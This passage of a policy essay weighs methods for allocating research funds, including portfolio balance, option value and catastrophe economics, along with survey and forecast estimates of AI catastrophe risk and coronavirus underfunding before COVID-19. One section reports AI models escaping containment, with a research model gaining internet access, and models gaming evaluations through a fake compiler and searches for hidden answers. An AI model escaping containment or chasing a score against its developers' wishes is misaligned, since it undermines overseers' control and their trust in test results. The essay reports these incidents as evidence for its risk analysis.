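A funder can have good reasons to distrust every measure described so far. Past deaths reveal little about new hazards, reviewers often disagree, and estimates of expected burden and returns depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. Under the portfolio method, a funder who can't tell which measure is right spreads the money over several kinds of problem, over short and long time horizons, and over safe and risky projects. If one measure turns out to be badly wrong, it will have misdirected only part of the budget.

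### Diversification at NIH

In its 1998 review, the Institute of Medicine urged NIH to pay more attention to disease burden but also defended spreading funds in this way. One chapter, *Criteria for Priority Setting*, examines five criteria that NIH had published the year before: public health needs, scientific quality, the potential for progress, a diversified portfolio, and support for training and equipment.

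NIH had argued that any single measure of need would neglect some patients. Funding by number of deaths would leave out arthritis and mental illness, which disable people for years. Funding by economic cost would give a lot to Alzheimer's disease and little or nothing to sudden infant death syndrome. Either measure would give too little to rare diseases, even though researchers have learned much about normal biology from studying them. NIH therefore tried to put some money into every area of health research, which the reviewers called a "hedge" against not knowing where advances will come from. They applied the same reasoning to the balance between near-term and long-term benefits. Funding only the application of current knowledge would leave many diseases without a cure forever, while funding only basic research would not help people who are ill now.

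In August 2026, NIH (2026) still listed portfolio balance as a criterion, beside scientific merit, scientific opportunity and public health needs. Under rules that NIH (2025) announced for funding decisions from January 2026, its institutes are to cover a breadth of topics and approaches.

### Diminishing returns

Even a funder that trusts its measures has a reason to spread its money across fields if each field's best ideas are funded first and later ones achieve less. Suppose it has $100 million for research on two problems, and the larger problem causes 90% of the burden. The burden method would split the money 90 to 10. Suppose also that spending $x million on the larger problem prevents 2,000√x DALYs, while spending the same amount on the smaller one prevents 1,000√x, so four times the money prevents only twice as many DALYs.

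At the 90–10 split, another million dollars would prevent about 105 DALYs in the large field and 158 in the small one, so the funder should move money to the small field until the marginal returns are equal:

1,000 / √(large field's budget) = 500 / √(small field's budget)

The best split is $80 million for the large field and $20 million for the small one. The small field's share of the money is twice its share of the burden because its research does half as much good as the large field's at any given budget, even though its burden is only a ninth as large. The best split is very sensitive to how much good the two fields' research does relative to each other.

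| Good done by the small field at a given budget, compared with the large one | Small field's best share |
|---|---|
| One ninth | 1.2% |
| One quarter | 5.9% |
| One third | 10% |
| One half | 20% |
| The same | 50% |

Diminishing returns don't always favour small fields. If the small field's research were only a ninth as productive as the large field's, in proportion to its burden, the field would get less than its burden share.

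Getting the split exactly right matters much less than funding both fields. In the original example, the 80–20 split prevents 22,361 DALYs and the 90–10 split prevents 22,136, a difference of 1%. Giving everything to the large field prevents only 20,000. A funder who thinks there is an even chance that the small field's research is worthless should halve that field's expected productivity, from one half to one quarter, but the small field would still get 5.9% of the money.

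However, the square root favors new fields because it makes the first few dollars extremely productive. Jones's curve starts less steeply, so its best budget can be zero. And if a field achieves nothing until it has enough trained people, a funder who spreads money thinly could end up with several fields too small to be useful.

### Keeping a choice open

Early research can also have option value, meaning that it makes a later choice possible or more attractive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that evidence will show, ten years from now, that advanced AI is very dangerous. The government could then start a $10 billion research programme that would be worth $100 billion if it succeeded. The programme would have a 40% chance of success if the government had already spent $200 million on training researchers and testing basic methods, and a 5% chance otherwise.

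Committing to the whole programme today would be a mistake, since it would cost $10.2 billion for an expected benefit of $4 billion (10% × 40% × $100 billion). Doing nothing until the evidence arrives is no better. The programme would then have an expected benefit of $5 billion and a cost of $10 billion, so the government would never start it. But if the government prepares now and decides later, the programme will be worth $30 billion should the bad news come:

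(40% × $100 billion) − $10 billion = $30 billion

A 10% chance of $30 billion is worth $3 billion, or 15 times the $200 million cost of preparing. In the other 90% of cases, the government loses the $200 million.

Much of the early money goes toward building a supply of qualified researchers. NIH warned in its criteria that extra spending on a disease is wasteful without promising leads and enough qualified investigators, and training a researcher takes much longer than raising a budget. Vaccine funders use similar reasoning. The head of CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, supports research on whole families of viruses because it should help the world respond quickly to a previously unknown virus.

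The $3 billion depends on getting the evidence in time to act on it. If a catastrophe came without warning, the government would never start the large programme. Alignment research would then be worth its cost only if the direct results of the early work were valuable enough.

### Insurance, and catastrophes that affect each other

People buy fire insurance even though insurers collect more than they pay out, because money is worth more to someone who has just lost a house. By the same reasoning, research that guards against severe disasters is worth more than the average loss it prevents.

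Economists often represent this with a utility of −1/c, where c is consumption, so each further loss hurts more than the one before. A 5% chance of losing 10% of consumption and a 1% chance of losing half both have an average loss of 0.5%, but under this formula people would give up about 0.55% of their consumption to remove the first risk and 0.99% to remove the second.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, compared bioterrorism with a climate catastrophe and found that risk aversion had a large effect on how much people would give up to avert each one. They assumed a 4% yearly chance of a bioterrorist attack that reduces consumption by about 3% on average, and a 0.4% yearly chance of a climate catastrophe that reduces it by about 20%. With moderate risk aversion, people would give up nearly the same share of consumption to avert either one, 4.7% for bioterrorism and 4.8%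 for climate. With twice the risk aversion, they would give up 7.9% for bioterrorism and 18% for climate.

Their main result is that a government can't judge large catastrophes one at a time. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless the government averts them. If there were only one, people would give up 33% of their consumption to avert it. With two, they would give up 40% to avert either one, because the other would leave them poorer and make each remaining dollar more valuable. But they would give up only 60% to avert both, rather than 80%, because after the first sacrifice they would have less to spare.

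Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since people would pay 40%. But once the government has averted one, people would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to avert the other, so it should stop there. Dealing with the most serious catastrophe first isn't always right either. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, the best policy is to avert the two lesser ones and leave the worst.

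Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures, some little more than guesses, for seven hazards: a deadly virus, climate, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. By these figures, a government with moderate risk aversion should avert all except climate and earthquakes. With high risk aversion, it should avert climate too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, even though the benefit of averting each of those three exceeds the cost.

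AI is not among the seven, and the model would be hard to extend to extinction. It treats the death of a given share of the population as at least as bad as losing five times that share of consumption, so a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would already count as the loss of all consumption. Extinction can also reverse the effect of other dangers on the value of prevention. People made poorer by one disaster would pay more to avoid the next, but preventing extinction from AI is worth less if something else is likely to kill everyone anyway.

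The warning against judging projects separately also matters less for research grants than for policies that cost several percent of consumption. Martin and Pindyck accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis when projects are few and small compared with the economy. A $100 million alignment programme would cost about 0.0003% of American GDP, so it would hardly affect what the country could spend on pandemics.

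### A place for Disease X

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a way to give research priority to a hazard that has not yet appeared. Si Mehand, Al-Shorbaji and colleagues (2018), in *The WHO R&D Blueprint*, describe how experts chose the diseases that most urgently needed new tests, vaccines and treatments. They scored 11 diseases on these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Spread from person to person | 23.9% |
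| Severity, including the share of patients who die | 16.3% |
| Public health conditions in the affected area | 13.8% |
| Possible effects on society | 12.9% |
| Potential of the pathogen to evolve | 12.6% |
| Other factors, such as a lack of immunity | 11.5% |
| Contact between people and animals | 9.2% |

The criteria do not include a count of past deaths. The scores were too close to rank the diseases, so the experts published an unordered list. They also included "Disease X", which stood for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people, or by a known one that had become more dangerous. According to WHO's *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts*, the entry is meant to encourage preparation useful against many diseases, including unknown ones.

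A French ranking went further and scored Disease X. Ploin, Alexandre and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritisation of infectious diseases from a public health perspective*, had physicians rate 95 diseases and groups of diseases on ten criteria. Disease X got the lowest possible mark for yearly cases but still came first or second, depending on how deadly it was assumed to be, while HIV came 28th. The number of cases carried less than 9% of the weight, so having none lowered Disease X's score by fewer than nine points out of 100.

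An AI catastrophe might rank as high as Disease X on a list like that, but this would be weak evidence that research on it deserved funding. Disease X is serious by definition, so it was bound to score well for its effects on society. Only one of the ten criteria covered how easily a disease might emerge and spread, and none required a probability estimate. Almost any disaster that someone can describe vividly would score well under such rules.

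Past harm can also influence the experts even when it isn't one of the criteria they are asked to score. Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues (2018) noticed in *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* that the diseases with the most support in the 2017 ranking had all recently caused major outbreaks.

WHO has since widened its search. For *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. The resulting plan calls for some research on every family, whether or not it seems likely to cause a pandemic. It adds more work on known threats and on prototype pathogens, because studying a prototype should also help with related pathogens. WHO compares the usual approach to looking for lost keys only under a streetlight, because researchers study the pathogens they already have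 data on, while the next pandemic may come from one that few people have studied.

### What a portfolio would give alignment

A funder who treated alignment the same way would give it a protected minimum of funding, even if its measured burden was close to zero. Diminishing returns support this because the first money may do the most good, and option value supports it because that money can sustain the field until there is better evidence.

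The method doesn't determine how large the minimum should be. A funder might decide that a viable field needs 100 research groups, each with £450,000 a year, the size of an average Alignment Project grant. That would cost £45 million a year. Another funder could choose 20 groups or 500, and either would fit the idea of balance equally well. Some proposals would reserve a fixed share of AI research spending for safety, but the percentage has to come from some other argument.

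Critics can fairly object that "balance" can justify any split. NIH could call its portfolio balanced whether HIV got far more money per DALY than chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, as it does now, or far less. The National Academies complained in 1998 that NIH did not explain how it combined its criteria, which left it open to the charge that it talked about health needs without acting on them.

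NIH's institute directors now have more freedom to fund a project because it balances the portfolio. About half of the institutes used to set paylines, cut-off scores that an application normally had to beat. NIH has told them to stop relying on these, and Virginia Tech's *National Institutes of Health Changes to Funding Paylines* warns applicants that even a score in the top 1–5% may not be enough. According to *NIH Ends Paylines for 2026 Funding*, critics fear that political priorities will replace paylines. NIH director Bhattacharya denied this in Bloomberg Law's *NIH Director Shares New Policy to Drive Grant Funding Decisions* (2025) and said institute directors would choose a portfolio that fits published strategic plans.

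One way to limit this freedom is to calculate the balance. In *Estimating the NIH Efficient Frontier*, Bisias, Lo and Watkins (2012) treated seven groups of diseases as investments. They estimated how much the years of life lost to each group had fallen after NIH spent money on it, how much that return varied, and how closely the groups' returns moved together. They then looked for the mix with the highest average return at each level of risk. By their estimate, NIH could have raised its return by 89% to 119% without taking more risk.

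Those gains are doubtful even for medicine. The model assumes that benefits are proportional to spending, so it leaves out diminishing returns. It also gives brain and nerve diseases a negative return, mainly because deaths from dementia were rising. Bisias and colleagues left HIV out of their main results because deaths fell so sharply after new drugs arrived that including it would have distorted the other results. Alignment has no record of past returns to put into such a model, and its largest benefit, if it ever came, would be a single event much more extreme than the fall in HIV deaths.

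Funders can better answer the critics by setting the rules before anyone knows who will gain from them. The National Academies recommended that NIH explain how it applies its criteria and evaluate the results. WHO had one group of experts set the weights and another score the diseases, and published both steps. To test whether the weights mattered, Si Mehand and colleagues gave every criterion the same weight, and only two diseases changed places. Doubling the weights of the most important criteria also made little difference.

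That stability is reassuring for a list of similar diseases, but a ranking that compared alignment with heart disease would depend much more on the weights. If the French ranking had used only the number of cases, Disease X would have received the lowest possible score instead of ranking first or second.

Someone also has to decide which fields get a minimum. WHO can use biologists' existing virus families, but no agreed list of future hazards exists. If alignment qualifies, so might AI-assisted fraud, engineered pathogens, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Researchers could also double their field's protected money by persuading the funder to count it as two fields. A funder could prevent this by setting one minimum for all unrealized hazards together, but it would then need another method to divide that money among them.

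## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to rank research?

A funder can reserve some money for alignment without estimating the danger, but needs to estimate the probability of catastrophe to decide whether alignment deserves more money than pandemic research. Ranked by expected deaths, AI comes above pandemics if its chance of causing extinction this century is more than about 3%, and below them if the chance is less than about 1%. Well-informed people have published estimates both above and below that range.

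### What AI researchers answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey sent to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 of them answered, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent saw one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Probability that the question asked for | Answers | Median | Mean |
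|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row is a reason for caution about these estimates. If people's inability to control AI causes the outcome, then AI advances have caused it too, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, yet its mean is. Different people answered the two questions, but the survey assigned them at random, and the gap between the means is larger than chance would usually produce. Naming a specific cause seems to have made respondents think the outcome was more likely.

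The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. That is good evidence against the suspicion, but it also suggests that the 5% contains little information, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as everyone else. Some may have meant only "unlikely, but possible".

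Selection can greatly affect the answers from other groups. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard were asked nearly the same question, and their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

### Specialists against skilled forecasters

AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including specialists in AI and other dangers and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on questions such as elections and wars. The AI specialists' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

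Four months of discussion barely changed this, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The groups still ended far apart, with a median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 of 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried group.

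The forecasters' record so far does not settle whose estimates of long-term risk are better. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

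Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than they did. Their error is weaker evidence that powerful AI will be deadly, because someone who underestimates the speed of progress can still be right that people will keep control.

### Newer panels, and why the answers differ

Forecasters' estimates depend a lot on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

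A study from late 2025 seems much more alarming. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The experts estimated that, if companies and governments add no new safeguards, the chance of catastrophe is 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and about 17% from misaligned AI. But "catastrophe" included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The survey's estimates can't go into a formula for expected deaths, because nobody knows how many of the catastrophes the experts imagined involve deaths.

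The format in which people give a probability can affect their estimate even more than the event does. In a 2023 survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025). Spread over the years to 2100, the first estimate implies about 5.5 million expected deaths a year, and the second implies seven deaths a year. Experts are used to small probabilities, so the format would probably change their estimates less, but nobody has shown how much less.

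Some of the disagreement would remain even if the questions were perfect. The sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 project still disagreed after having eight weeks to clear up misunderstandings about wording. Unequal knowledge may explain a little of this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic concepts in AI safety. The rest seems to come from different starting assumptions. Some people start from the fact that humanity has survived every technology so far, and others from the thought that nobody has ever kept control of something more capable than themselves. Very little evidence bears directly on which starting point is better.

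### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a tested theory or a good track record, and they argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Insurers can price a driver's risk because they have data on thousands of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for AI, and we can learn almost nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superhuman system. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a tiny risk estimate, but it would apply to current AI, not the systems people are worried about.

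Researchers can sometimes use theory to estimate a risk when there are no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but astronomers know how often smaller ones strike, and they can use physics to estimate the damage from an asteroid's size. No comparable theory connects an AI system's abilities to the chance that it kills everyone.

A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates of small risks are accurate, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating those risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Showing reliably that the first is better would take roughly 100 million forecasts under a common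 rule that scores the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and about a trillion under another that squares the error.

Those enormous numbers depend on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. A few hundred independent hazards like AI would be enough to tell whether a forecaster who put the risk of catastrophe at 3% was more accurate than one who put it at 0.38%. Across 300 hazards, the first would expect nine catastrophes and the second about one. But there aren't 300 such hazards, and after the first extinction no one would be left to check the forecasts.

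Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be biased upwards, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Underestimates may deserve as much attention, but Narayanan and Kapoor set them aside because they are mainly arguing against policies that restrict AI development.

### Does refusing a number help?

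A funder who won't state a probability of AI catastrophe still has to set a budget for alignment research. As AI Impacts says, policy decisions rest on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes those guesses down.

Suppose the US government turns down a $100 million alignment programme. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the programme pays for itself if

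probability of extinction × share of it that the programme removes > 1 in 34 million

A government that refuses the programme on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if the programme would reduce the chance of extinction by less than 1 in 34 million. If the programme would remove 1% of the risk, that implies a chance of extinction below 1 in 340,000, which would be a bold forecast. But a government could also put the risk at 5% and refuse because it thinks the research would achieve nothing.

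Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also much stronger against some policies than others. They think a state must be able to justify limits on freedom to the people those limits harm, and a guess about extinction is a poor justification for banning the release of an AI model. A research grant limits people's freedom only through taxes. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Alignment research that also makes ordinary AI products more reliable could pass that test, but work useful only against superhuman systems would not.

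Molly Hickman's *A case for nuanced risk assessment* also replies that probabilities let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI. This works for AI progress, but the tournament's results suggest that it won't identify whom to trust about extinction.

### When uncertainty raises the estimate

It is tempting to treat a very uncertain probability as a small one. Suppose a funder is 90% sure that AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each year, and gives the other 10% to a chance of one in 1,000. The probability to use for expected deaths is the average:

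(0.9 × 0.0001%) + (0.1 × 0.1%) ≈ 0.01%

That is about 830,000 expected deaths a year, more than the lower estimate for pandemics, and nearly all of them come from the view that the funder thinks is probably wrong. Bates objects in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and calculates that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That calculation is useful for judging how large the risk probably is, but expected deaths depend on the average.

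The economist Martin Weitzman made a more radical argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have limited data on how much the planet will warm, so they are unsure even how wide the range of possible outcomes is. Averaging over the possible widths gives a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes stay fairly likely. An extra dollar also becomes more valuable as people get poorer. Suppose that each further tenfold fall in consumption is a tenth as likely. If the utility of consumption c is −1/c, each such fall makes an extra dollar 100 times more valuable. Each step therefore adds ten times as much to the dollar's expected value as the one before, and the sum is infinite. This implies that people should give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst case, a result Weitzman called the "dismal theorem". He didn't recommend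 unlimited spending, and noted that the answer becomes finite once someone puts a limit on how bad the loss of civilization would be, though it then depends heavily on that limit.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result requires both a sufficiently fat tail and a dollar whose value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of a dollar has a ceiling, a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one.

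For a funder who counts only people now alive, the critics are right about AI too, because the loss can't exceed 8.2 billion lives. Only the simple average above still holds, and it is easy to abuse. Anyone who persuades a funder to give a frightening story a 10% weight can get a large budget, so the funder should ask what evidence supports the 10%.

### Official risk assessments

Governments have mostly avoided estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. The UK's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores about 90 acute risks for likelihood and impact, and gives a pandemic a 5–25% chance and the highest impact score. The government describes AI in a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025), which covers slower-moving problems and doesn't score them. Moving AI to the register wouldn't help much with ranking, because the highest band for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so human extinction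 would score the same as a disaster that killed 2,000 people.

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and the research organization RAND prepared one for the Department of Homeland Security. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. RAND could estimate how often large asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, but it gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. It treated AI largely as something that could make other disasters more likely. Omitting the probability is honest, but an official who uses the assessment to set a budget may treat the missing number as zero.

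### What the incidents of 2026 add

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). How much a near miss like this should change an estimate depends on how much more likely it is if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't:

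new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance if it is not)

If the incident is twice as likely in the dangerous case, someone who started at 3% should move to 5.8%, and someone who started at 0.38% should move to 0.76%. The first estimate is still nearly eight times the second. The second person would need three such independent incidents to reach 3%.

Even a ratio of two may be too high. Engineers make mistakes when they isolate computer systems, so some models would escape whether or not AI is heading for disaster. OpenAI's response also matters, since it now runs its frontier training with no live internet access and has its strongest models test the containment continually. The barriers failed at one of the best-funded companies in the world, but people noticed and fixed them, so both pessimists and optimists can cite the incident.

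The fake compiler and the agents that searched for hidden answers are better evidence for a narrower claim, that training can produce systems that pursue a score against their developers' wishes. Anyone who gave a low estimate because they doubted this should raise it. Many sceptics instead doubt that such behaviour could grow into a global disaster before anyone stopped it. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Governments have shown that they can act. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, though only after the models' release.

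### Which disagreements change the rank

The table shows the main estimates as expected deaths, assuming a constant yearly risk and a population of 8.2 billion. For comparison, the estimates for pandemics were 720,000 and 2.5 million deaths a year.

| Source | Estimate | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.0016% | 130,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 400,000 |
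| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 3.2 million |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% within 100 years | 0.05% | 4.2 million |
| Worried group, 2023 | 20% by 2100 | 0.29% | 24 million |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 2% by 2100 | 0.027% | at least 220,000 |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | at least 1.2 million |

The figures for AI researchers and the two 2023 groups are too high to the extent that those people had in mind outcomes that humanity survives. The figures in the last two rows include only the minimum death toll, 10% of the population.

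Whether AI ranks above or below pandemics depends on whether a funder uses the estimates of superforecasters or those of AI specialists. The much more prominent disagreement, between people who say 3% and people who say 20%, doesn't affect that ranking. It does matter to a funder who uses Jones's model with the full ten years of cost, because 3% by 2100 is only about 0.4% a decade, which is too low to justify any spending, while 20% is almost 3% a decade, which is just high enough.

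It is easier to judge whether alignment deserves more funding than it gets now. At the flat rate of $313 per DALY, the superforecasters' median estimate would justify spending about $210 million a year in the United States alone, and the sceptics' would justify about $67 million. The whole Alignment Project fund was £27 million. The justified US spending would fall to about the size of that fund if a funder put the chance of extinction by 2100 near 0.06%, half the sceptics' estimate.

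Only part of the danger comes from misalignment, but these budgets count all of it. The 2026 panel's catastrophes could include an engineered virus that a person made with the help of an obedient AI. If misaligned systems account for only half of the risk under rapid progress, the minimum toll from misalignment falls from 1.2 million to about 600,000 a year, below both pandemic estimates. Few surveys separate misalignment from other causes, so a funder could learn more from a good estimate of its share than from another survey about extinction.

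A person's comparisons of risks may also be more reliable than their absolute estimates, since someone who exaggerates one small probability will probably exaggerate the others. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel attributes about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Even 30% would still be a large share for a field that most official tables leave blank.

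## Coronavirus research before COVID-19: was it underfunded, and what did that cost?

Nobody can yet check estimates of the danger from AI, but coronaviruses are a hazard that looked minor, judging by the harm they had done, and then caused a catastrophe. By the end of 2019, the two deadliest coronaviruses known to infect people had killed about 1,600 people worldwide. One causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which spread from China in late 2002 and disappeared in 2004. The other causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which appeared in 2012 and spreads mainly from camels and inside hospitals. A close relative of the SARS virus then caused COVID-19, which has killed about 1.2 million Americans.

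Many virologists say governments underfunded their field before COVID-19. Whether they are right depends on which funding method governments should have followed and on what the extra research would have achieved.

### Money after each outbreak

Public and charitable funders in the G20 countries spent $104.9 billion on infectious-disease research from 2000 to 2017. About $0.5 billion of it, or 0.5%, went to coronaviruses, according to *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* (Head, Brown and colleagues, 2020). HIV received $42.1 billion and influenza $4.4 billion. Nearly half of the coronavirus money came in two years, one just after SARS and the other just after a surge of MERS cases.

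| Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | NIAID money for SARS | $51 million, up from at most $5 million a year |
| 2004 | New coronavirus awards, G20 funders | $150 million |
| 2015 | New coronavirus awards, G20 funders | $88 million |
| The other 16 years from 2000 to 2017 | New coronavirus awards, G20 funders | about $16 million a year |
| 2018 | Coronavirus research worldwide | $41 million |

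The 2003 figures come from Quartz, and the 2018 figure comes from *Keep focus on emerging infections, Disease X* (2020). Even at the height of concern about SARS, the $51 million was only 1.4% of NIAID's budget.

The decline reached laboratories later than the table suggests, because an award can pay for several years of work. The number of NIH coronavirus grants rose from 28 in 2002 to a peak of 103 in 2008 and then fell, according to Undark's *For Experts Who Study Coronaviruses, a Grim Vindication*. Researchers left the field as funding fell. "They rush in and they rush out," said Susan Weiss, a virologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Large groups with shared grants mostly kept going, while scientists who ran small laboratories moved to other subjects.

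Public Citizen's *Blind Spot* counts $685 million in NIH's own coronavirus projects and grants from 2003 to early 2020, or about $40 million a year. This is higher than Head and colleagues' figure for NIH, partly because it includes years after 2017 and any project with some coronavirus work. It is still only about 0.1% of NIH's spending.

From 2016 to 2018, coronavirus research received about $115 million worldwide, while Ebola research received $1.1 billion, according to Research Professional News' *Infectious disease outbreaks see huge spikes in R&D funding*. But some funding that would help against a coronavirus was counted in other categories. Spending on Disease X and on general tools, such as adaptable vaccine technologies and broad antiviral drugs, grew from about $14 million in 2016 to more than $171 million in 2018.

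By 2019 no company had a coronavirus drug or vaccine on the market. Public Citizen counted 16 active industry projects against coronaviruses, six of which had reached human trials. All six were in phase I, the small trials that mainly test safety, and all six depended on public money.

### Spike and plateau in six epidemics

Coronavirus research followed a pattern common to other epidemics. Bobrowski, Melo-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from history*, found that research surged and soon levelled off after each of six epidemics: bird flu, SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika. They counted papers and clinical trials in the first 24 weeks of each outbreak, then tracked papers on antiviral drugs and NIH funding for them over the following years. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies*, found that papers on SARS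 peaked at 716 in 2004 and then declined for 15 years.

Bobrowski and colleagues argue that steady funding would have produced coronavirus treatments, citing HIV as evidence. Doctors had a first HIV drug, AZT, six years after the epidemic began, and dozens of drugs and combinations followed. Bobrowski and colleagues credit this progress to the growth of federal HIV funding, which reached $34.8 billion in 2019. But most of that money pays for care and prevention, and NIH spent about $3.0 billion on HIV research that year.

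The comparison is also unfair to the other epidemics. HIV never went away, so researchers always had patients for their trials and companies always had customers. Those patients help to explain both the steady funding and the drugs. SARS vanished within two years, and no amount of money could have paid for a trial of whether a SARS drug cured people who had SARS. (Bobrowski and colleagues were also too gloomy in reporting that no drugs had emerged for any of the six. Older influenza drugs work against swine flu, and American regulators approved two antibody treatments for Ebola later in 2020.)

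### Two projects that stalled

A team in Houston led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi spent about five years on a SARS vaccine. They were ready to test it in 2016, but by then funders had turned to MERS, Ebola and Zika, according to Texas Monthly's *Inside the Frantic and Frustrating Race to Develop a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). The team couldn't find investors or grants for human trials and put the vaccine in a freezer.

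In early 2020, KHOU, a Houston television station, reported that the scientists had been "close to a vaccine". But in ABC13's *Potential coronavirus vaccine may be tucked away in Houston freezer, researchers say*, Bottazzi called the vaccine "half-baked" because it had never gone through toxicology or human testing. No one knew yet whether a vaccine designed for SARS would protect people from the new virus.

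The pause may have delayed a COVID-19 vaccine. The team later used the same approach to design Corbevax, which is cheap and can be stored in an ordinary refrigerator. India authorized it in December 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines reached patients elsewhere. If the SARS version had already been through safety trials, Corbevax could perhaps have been ready many months sooner, though probably not before the fastest vaccines. That would have mattered most in countries that were waiting for doses.

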